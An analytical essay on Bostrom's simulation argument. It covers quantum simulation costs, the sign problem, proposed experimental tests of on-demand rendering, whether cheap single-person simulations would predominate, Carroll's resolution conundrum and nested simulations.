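Simulating an ordinary computer takes roughly as much computation as the computer itself performs, but simulating a quantum system can take enormously more. A row of 300 coins, each showing heads or tails, takes 300 bits to describe. A full description of 300 quantum particles with two possible states each needs a number for every combination of states, because the combinations interfere with one another until somebody measures the particles. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2×10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

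Each extra particle doubles the list. A program can save memory by working through the combinations one at a time, but its running time then grows exponentially instead. All known classical methods that avoid this growth rely on special features that not every system has.

Quantum Monte Carlo, a popular shortcut, rewrites a quantum system as a collection of possible configurations, each with a weight, and samples them at random according to those weights. This works well if the weights are all zero or positive, because the program can then treat them as probabilities. In many systems some weights are negative or complex, which physicists call the sign problem.

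Sometimes a different description of the same system removes the bad weights. A change of description is local if it combines each particle only with others nearby. Ringel and Kovrizhin (2017), in *Quantized gravitational responses, the sign problem, and quantum complexity*, proved that no such change removes the bad weights for materials in which heat flows in quantized amounts at right angles to a temperature difference.

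The proof uses the edges of the material, where excitations travel in one direction only. If none of the weights were negative or complex, every excitation would need a mirror-image partner travelling the other way along the same edge. The material has no such partners, so no description without negative or complex weights exists. Ringel and Kovrizhin set aside nonlocal versions of the method and did not claim to rule out every classical algorithm.

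The University of Oxford opened its press release, *Gravitational twists help theoretical physicists shed light on quantum complexity* (2017), with the question of whether we live in a computer simulation. It said the pair had proved a simulation of this effect "impossible as a matter of principle", and specified the type of algorithm only later in the release. News outlets then reported that physicists had disproved the simulation hypothesis.

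In *Because you asked*, Aaronson identified four gaps between the paper and the headlines, and considered each one fatal. The paper covers only one family of algorithms. A paper covering all of them would still have to rely on the widespread belief that classical computers cannot efficiently simulate quantum ones, because proving it would require settling one of the hardest questions in complexity theory. The simulators might use a quantum computer. Even with only a classical one, they could spend a trillion years computing each second of our experience.

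Bostrom also replies that the simulators could use quantum computers, or could fake the appearance of a quantum system without computing its physics. Faking the effect in Ringel and Kovrizhin's paper would be easy because theory already predicts the quantized values, so a simulator could look up the right one and display it on the meter.

### Could a quantum computer expose the simulators?

Quantum effects become much harder to fake if the quantum system does something useful. A commenter on *Because you asked* pointed out that ancestor-simulators would live under physics like ours, so a strong enough result in complexity theory could at least rule out purely classical ancestor-simulations. In reply, Aaronson described a world that runs on classical computers and imitates quantum effects only roughly and only when needed. He suggested that one of the main scientific reasons to build large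 quantum computers is to test, and presumably refute, the idea that we live in such a world.

A large quantum computer falls under Bostrom's exception for machines with checkable results. In the standard example, it could quickly find the prime factors of a very large number, and anyone could confirm them by multiplying. A classical simulator would soon run out of memory if it simulated the machine in full. At about 100 bits per amplitude (the number attached to each combination of states), 150 quantum bits would fill the whole memory of Vazza's Jupiter-sized computer.

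However, the simulators need to produce only the machine's answers. By cryptographers' usual estimates, factoring a 2,048-bit number with classical methods takes around 10³⁴ operations, which the planet-sized computer could perform in about ten nanoseconds. A 15,360-bit number would take around 10⁷⁷, far too many for that computer. But if somebody inside the simulation had made the number by multiplying two primes, the simulators could look the primes up. A convincing test would therefore need a machine that could factor enormous numbers whose factors nobody had chosen.

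Building large quantum computers would count heavily against simulators who have only classical computers of the size Bostrom describes. As Aaronson says, it would do nothing to rule out simulators with quantum computers. Those are the likelier kind in Bostrom's argument, because physics that lets us build large quantum computers would let a mature civilization build them too. The simulators could then reproduce our quantum computers without the work growing exponentially.

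### Trying to catch the rendering

The physicist Tom Campbell thinks quantum experiments could directly reveal on-demand rendering. *On testing the simulation theory* (Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a simulation with limited resources would produce a result only when it became available to a conscious observer, not when a machine detected it. The paper proposes several tests based on the double-slit experiment, in which particles sent one at a time through two slits build up a striped interference pattern on a screen. The stripes vanish if detectors establish which slit each particle used.

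In one test, data from the slit detectors goes on one USB drive in each pair, and data from the screen goes on the other. Before anyone reads either drive, the experimenters destroy half of the slit drives, chosen at random, and remove every trace of the data from the computer. Campbell and colleagues would count the test as a success if stripes appeared on a screen drive only when the matching slit drive had been destroyed.

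Standard quantum mechanics predicts no stripes on any of the drives. Qureshi (2025), in *The Enigma of Delayed Choice Quantum Eraser*, explains that interference disappears as soon as a physical system retains the path information, even if nobody reads it. Interference can return in experiments that erase the information, but that requires careful handling of the quantum system that holds it, which smashing a USB drive does not involve. Discussing a recent experiment that treated the slit itself as a quantum object, the physicist Jian-Wei Pan, speaking to Physics World, similarly attributed the loss of interference to entanglement, the quantum link between the particle and whatever carries a trace of its path.

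Campbell's team raised money on Kickstarter and, according to IFLScience, took the tests to California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, and an unnamed Canadian university. The University of Arizona's speaker page, *TSC 2026 Speaker*, still lists the first results as expected in late 2023 or early 2024. The only reported outcome is in *Thomas Warren Campbell*, an entry in the Psi Encyclopedia, a reference work on psychical research. The entry cites a personal communication from David Chartrand, who said that seven experiments over three years at Polytechnique Montréal had falsified one version of Campbell's hypothesis. The results are unpublished, though Chartrand had little reason to invent a failure, since he is executive director of Campbell's own research centre.

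A negative result would do little to weaken Bostrom's argument. Campbell and colleagues treat observers as players whose decisions come from outside the simulation, so the program may be unable to predict those decisions. Bostrom's observers are part of the program, and his simulators could compute the pattern that quantum mechanics predicts.

Campbell and colleagues also suggest that quantum mechanics looks like the product of a program saving computation, because outcomes seem to stay undecided until somebody needs them. But leaving an outcome undecided saves no computation if the program has to track every alternative and how they interfere. A world of particles with definite positions would be far easier to simulate on a classical computer. Simulators who wanted to save computation would have had little reason to choose quantum mechanics, unless they were copying a world that already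 had it.

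## What follows if cheap simulations are the common kind

Bostrom thinks that even if simulators had enough computing power for full-physics simulations, we would be unlikely to live in one. He explains in the FAQ that a fixed amount of computation allows vastly more simplified simulations than complete ones. But a simulation of one city, one person or one afternoon takes less computation than a simulation of all human history. If the simulations that need the least computation are the most common, perhaps we should expect to live in one of those.

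### Simulated persons per operation

Whether that follows depends on how many people a given amount of computation supports, not how many simulations. Simulated persons per operation is the number of conscious people in a simulation divided by the total number of operations used to run the minds and the environment.

The table divides up 10⁴² operations, the number Bostrom's planet-sized computer performs in one second. It is based on the upper figure in his paper, 10³⁶ operations for 10¹¹ people, and on the assumption that the environment and any other characters take almost no computation.

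| Kind of simulation | Operations each | Number of simulations | People | Total years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor-simulation | 10³⁶ | 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ | 5×10¹⁸ |
| One whole life | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ | 5×10¹⁸ |
| Ten minutes of one life | 4×10¹⁸ | 2.5×10²³ | 2.5×10²³ | 5×10¹⁸ |

In 2003, Bostrom played down single-person simulations by noting that there would have to be about 100 billion of them for every ancestor-simulation before most simulated people lived in one. But simulators would reach that ratio just by splitting their computing power equally between the two kinds. If they devoted slightly more to single lives than to whole histories, most simulated people would be in single-person simulations.

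Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, conclude that simple, one-person simulations should be the most common because they need little computation. But they assume that the chance of being in a given kind of simulation depends on the number of runs. If it depends on the number of people, whole-life simulations gain no advantage in the table from needing little computation.

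Very short simulations have the advantage by a factor of 2.5 million if we count people. That advantage disappears if we count experience, as Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) does by weighting each mind by how long it lasts. Counting experience seems better for someone wondering which kind of simulation their present moment is in.

### Can the other characters be cheap?

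A single-life simulation uses its computation more efficiently only if one person's private world, including everyone they meet, takes less computation than one person's share of a common world. Bostrom doubted that it would, because he thought it unclear how much less computation "shadow-people" would need than real ones, and not obvious that anything could behave exactly like a human without being conscious.

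Suppose that each simulated person is accompanied, on average, by one shadow-person, who takes half as much computation as a real mind. The number of people simulated per operation then falls by a third. If a shadow-person has to work like a mind to be convincing, and so takes as much computation as one, it is probably conscious, and the simulators have simulated two people instead of one. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Preston Greene expects this outcome because he thinks that matching human behaviour would require nearly the same computational processes as a human mind.

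In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) asks how a New Yorker in a city-sized simulation could remember a long video call with a friend in California. The simulation has to generate the friend's half of the conversation, and the friend will mention other people, who may appear on video too. He thinks this quickly leads to simulating billions of people. Language models might generate these conversations with less computation, but Chalmers counts a model that can pass for a friend as a high-grade simulation itself.

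Chalmers also argues that if there were a million single-person simulations for every simulation of a billion people, a simulated person would still be a thousand times more likely to be in a large one. Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, answers that the computation large simulations require may outweigh this numerical advantage, and observes that our own planet-scale models, such as climate models, represent people only in aggregate. Chalmers replies that he has already allowed for the difference in computation by assuming that small simulations are far more numerous, and that a simulated person is still more likely to be in a large one as long as small simulations outnumber large ones by less than about a billion to one.

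But if the computation a simulation needs is proportional to its population, dividing computation equally between small and large simulations gives a billion small ones for each large one. The greater number of small simulations then cancels out the greater population of large ones. Which kind we are more likely to be in depends on how simulators would divide their computation. Chalmers finds the scientific motives for large simulations clearer, but still gives at least a one-in-ten chance that we are in a small one, if we are simulated at all. That seems about as much confidence as the argument allows.

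### Carroll's resolution conundrum

The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016), raised a different problem about cheap simulations. He set out the usual reasoning in seven steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. We can easily imagine creating many simulated civilizations.
2. Anything that easy to imagine probably happens somewhere in the universe.
3. So simulated people probably outnumber people like us over our universe's lifetime.
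4. We can just as easily imagine that a higher civilization is simulating our universe, among many others.
5. We should assume that we are typical of all observers.
6. A typical observer is in a simulation at some level.
7. So we probably are too.

Carroll then adds a point from an audience member at a conference in Banff. A simulated civilization has less computing power than its simulators, so simulations within simulations must get coarser until they reach a level where nobody can simulate a civilization. Most observers live at that level. If every civilization above it runs a thousand simulations, the bottom level contains about 99.9% of all civilizations. We should therefore expect to be unable to run simulations, but the argument starts from the idea that we could easily run them. Carroll concludes that one of the premises must be false. He finds the first questionable and the fifth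 almost entirely unjustified.

In his podcast episode *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, Carroll put a simpler version of the argument to Bostrom, saying that most observers should find themselves in the "clunkiest" simulations because coarse ones are easier to run. Bostrom answered that simulators also care about benefits, and that the most common purposes might require more than the minimum resolution. That could explain why our world isn't clunky, but it doesn't remove the conflict between the first premise and the conclusion.

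The conflict disappears because Bostrom needs somebody in base reality to be able to run simulations, and we could lack that ability without contradicting him. Our only evidence is that physics appears to permit very powerful computers, and people at the bottom level of simulation could have the same evidence. Their simulators could let them calculate what a planet-sized computer would do, then intervene when they tried to build one.

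The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The View From Ground Level*, a half-joking reply to Carroll, assumed that a bottom-level world would have to look much stranger, with either no general-purpose computers or minds that run on a physics its own scientists could never discover. He reasoned that any general-purpose computer could simulate a world given enough time and resources. But the bottom level lacks the resources, so its inhabitants could have ordinary laptops and a sound neuroscience.

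This answer to Carroll also protects the simulation argument from his fifth premise, because Bostrom's indifference principle covers only people with experiences like ours. But anyone who gives this answer must accept that our estimates of what we could compute in our own future may be badly wrong.

### Is our experience too good?

In *Are we living in a computer simulation?* (2026), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the quality of our experience is evidence that we are not in a simulation. He thinks most programs that generated a simulated person's experience would make it much poorer, more fragmented and more chaotic than ours. Rich, coherent experience is therefore more likely outside a simulation than inside one.

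Schwarz questions the obvious objection that simulators would want coherent experiences. The computer might have formed by chance, with nobody running it, and if there are simulators, we have no prior knowledge of their aims.

This argument works better against simulations in general than against Bostrom's. Schwarz considers all the programs that might generate experience, whereas Bostrom considers only those that civilizations descended from people like us would choose to run. The aims of those civilizations are uncertain, but we can say something about them. In a reply that Schwitzgebel published in *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument* (2011), Bostrom said that we should be diffident about working out such motives but needn't despair. Chalmers suggests that simulators would have the same reasons as people who run simulations today, such as science, engineering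 and prediction. Many of those uses would need simulated people who could keep a job and remember the previous week.

Schwarz's point still affects the count. In the earlier example where each interested civilization ran a million simulations, 99% of people were simulated. If only one simulation in a thousand gave its inhabitants experience as coherent as ours, simulated people would make up only about 9% of those with such experience. With a trillion simulations each, the same reduction would hardly matter. Using less computation per simulation therefore helps Bostrom's argument only if the share of simulations with coherent experience doesn't fall faster than the number of simulations rises.

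### Simulations inside simulations

When a simulated civilization runs its own simulations, the computers in base reality have to perform those operations too. Suppose each ancestor-simulation takes 10³⁶ operations of its own, and its inhabitants run a thousand more. The first level then takes 10³⁶ operations, the second 10³⁹ and the third 10⁴². Nesting doesn't produce more people for the same amount of computation, because a mind at the tenth level takes at least as many operations in base reality as a mind at the first.

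Simulating even one mature civilization would take a great deal of computation. If the simulated people built a single planet-sized computer and used it fully, the simulators might have to supply about a quadrillion times as much computation as eight billion brains need.

In 2003, Bostrom wrote that if simulating a mature civilization takes a prohibitive amount of computing power, we should expect the simulators to end our simulation when we are about to reach maturity. In his 2025 version, the simulators could instead stop simulated civilizations from using too much computing power, or end a civilization without ending the individuals in it. Unless base reality permits infinite computation, he expects most civilizations to be "leaf nodes", which are simulated but never run genuine simulations of their own.

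Ending simulations early also complicates Bostrom's first possibility. If most civilizations are simulated and simulators stop nearly all of those before maturity, then almost no civilizations mature. The first and third possibilities would both be true, even if civilizations in base reality usually survived. To avoid this overlap, f_P in his formula has to count only unsimulated civilizations.

The leaf-node view conflicts with another of Bostrom's 2003 claims, that if we ever ran ancestor-simulations, we would have to conclude that we were simulated. If every simulated civilization were a leaf node, running an ancestor-simulation would prove that we were in base reality. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, also rejects the common view that running simulations must raise the odds that we are in one.

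In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* (*Analysis*), Harris argues that glitches should be more likely in more deeply nested simulations. Programming mistakes at one level can cause errors in the levels that depend on it, and deeper nesting is more likely to exhaust the computing power of base reality. Harris assumes that nobody has observed a glitch, so this might seem to show that we are not in a deeply nested simulation.

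Harris doesn't draw that conclusion, because there may be far more simulations at deeper levels. If each level has a thousand times as many simulations as the one above, and the share without glitches is a tenth as large, the number without glitches still grows a hundredfold per level. If the share is instead a ten-thousandth as large, the number shrinks tenfold. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. A shortage of processing speed also needn't cause glitches, since the simulation could just run more slowly, though a shortage of memory would be harder to hide.

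Harris mainly argues that the danger of overload gives mature civilizations a reason not to run simulations. A civilization that might itself be simulated risks being shut down, either because the computers below it fail or because its simulators act to protect themselves. He concludes that Bostrom's second possibility is probably true.

The incentive is real, but it would have to deter almost every mature civilization for most people to be unsimulated. Suppose one civilization in a hundred matures, and each mature civilization interested in running simulations runs a million. Then fewer than one mature civilization in ten thousand could be interested. Simulators could also reduce the danger by preventing their simulations from running simulations of their own, as Bostrom suggests.

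### Can evidence from inside a simulation support the argument?

Bostrom's premise that mature civilizations would have enough computing power to run many simulations rests on measurements made in this world. If this world is simulated, those measurements may be wrong about base reality. Harris argues that a method that seems to us to need little computing power might need little only compared with our simulated resources.

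The problem is worse if simulations that use little computation are common. A faithful ancestor-simulation would copy the physics that its makers' ancestors observed, so its inhabitants could learn a fair amount about base reality. But simulators who only wanted to make a few hours convincing would not need to get the physics of computing right, so the inhabitants could be wrong about what computers in base reality can do.

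Bostrom replies that his argument doesn't depend on knowing whether we are in a simulation. If we are, base reality permits simulations and contains at least one, and he says the third possibility is true. If we are not, our evidence is about base reality, and the original argument shows that at least one of the three possibilities is probably true.

The first case needs a small correction, because being in a simulation doesn't show that nearly everyone like us is in one. Our simulation could be a rare exception. But the reply succeeds if the third possibility is read as the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we are in a simulation. Bostrom then needs the evidence about computing to be reliable only if we are unsimulated, and in that case we have no special reason to distrust it.

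The reply does not show that we are probably simulated. Schwarz thinks arguments for that stronger conclusion undermine themselves, because believing it would remove our grounds for trusting the evidence that led to it. He compares them to the argument that we are probably Boltzmann brains, short-lived brains that form by chance with false memories. The physics that predicts them also implies that we live on a planet, which would be false if we were such brains. His solution is to reject indifference and give very little initial credence to any hypothesis on which our empirical methods fail.

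The comparison is only partly fair. Being simulated doesn't contradict the claim that civilizations can run simulations, and Schwarz grants that believing the simulation hypothesis on empirical grounds may be coherent. But Bostrom's two cases give no reason to reject Schwarz's low starting probability, and we can't infer from them how much computation our simulators, if we have any, would have available.

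They also do not protect the premise about computing power from its critics. If we are not simulated, Bostrom has to take all the physical evidence at face value, including any that counts against him. If that evidence showed that even observer-level simulations needed too much computing power to run in large numbers, his three-way conclusion would no longer follow.
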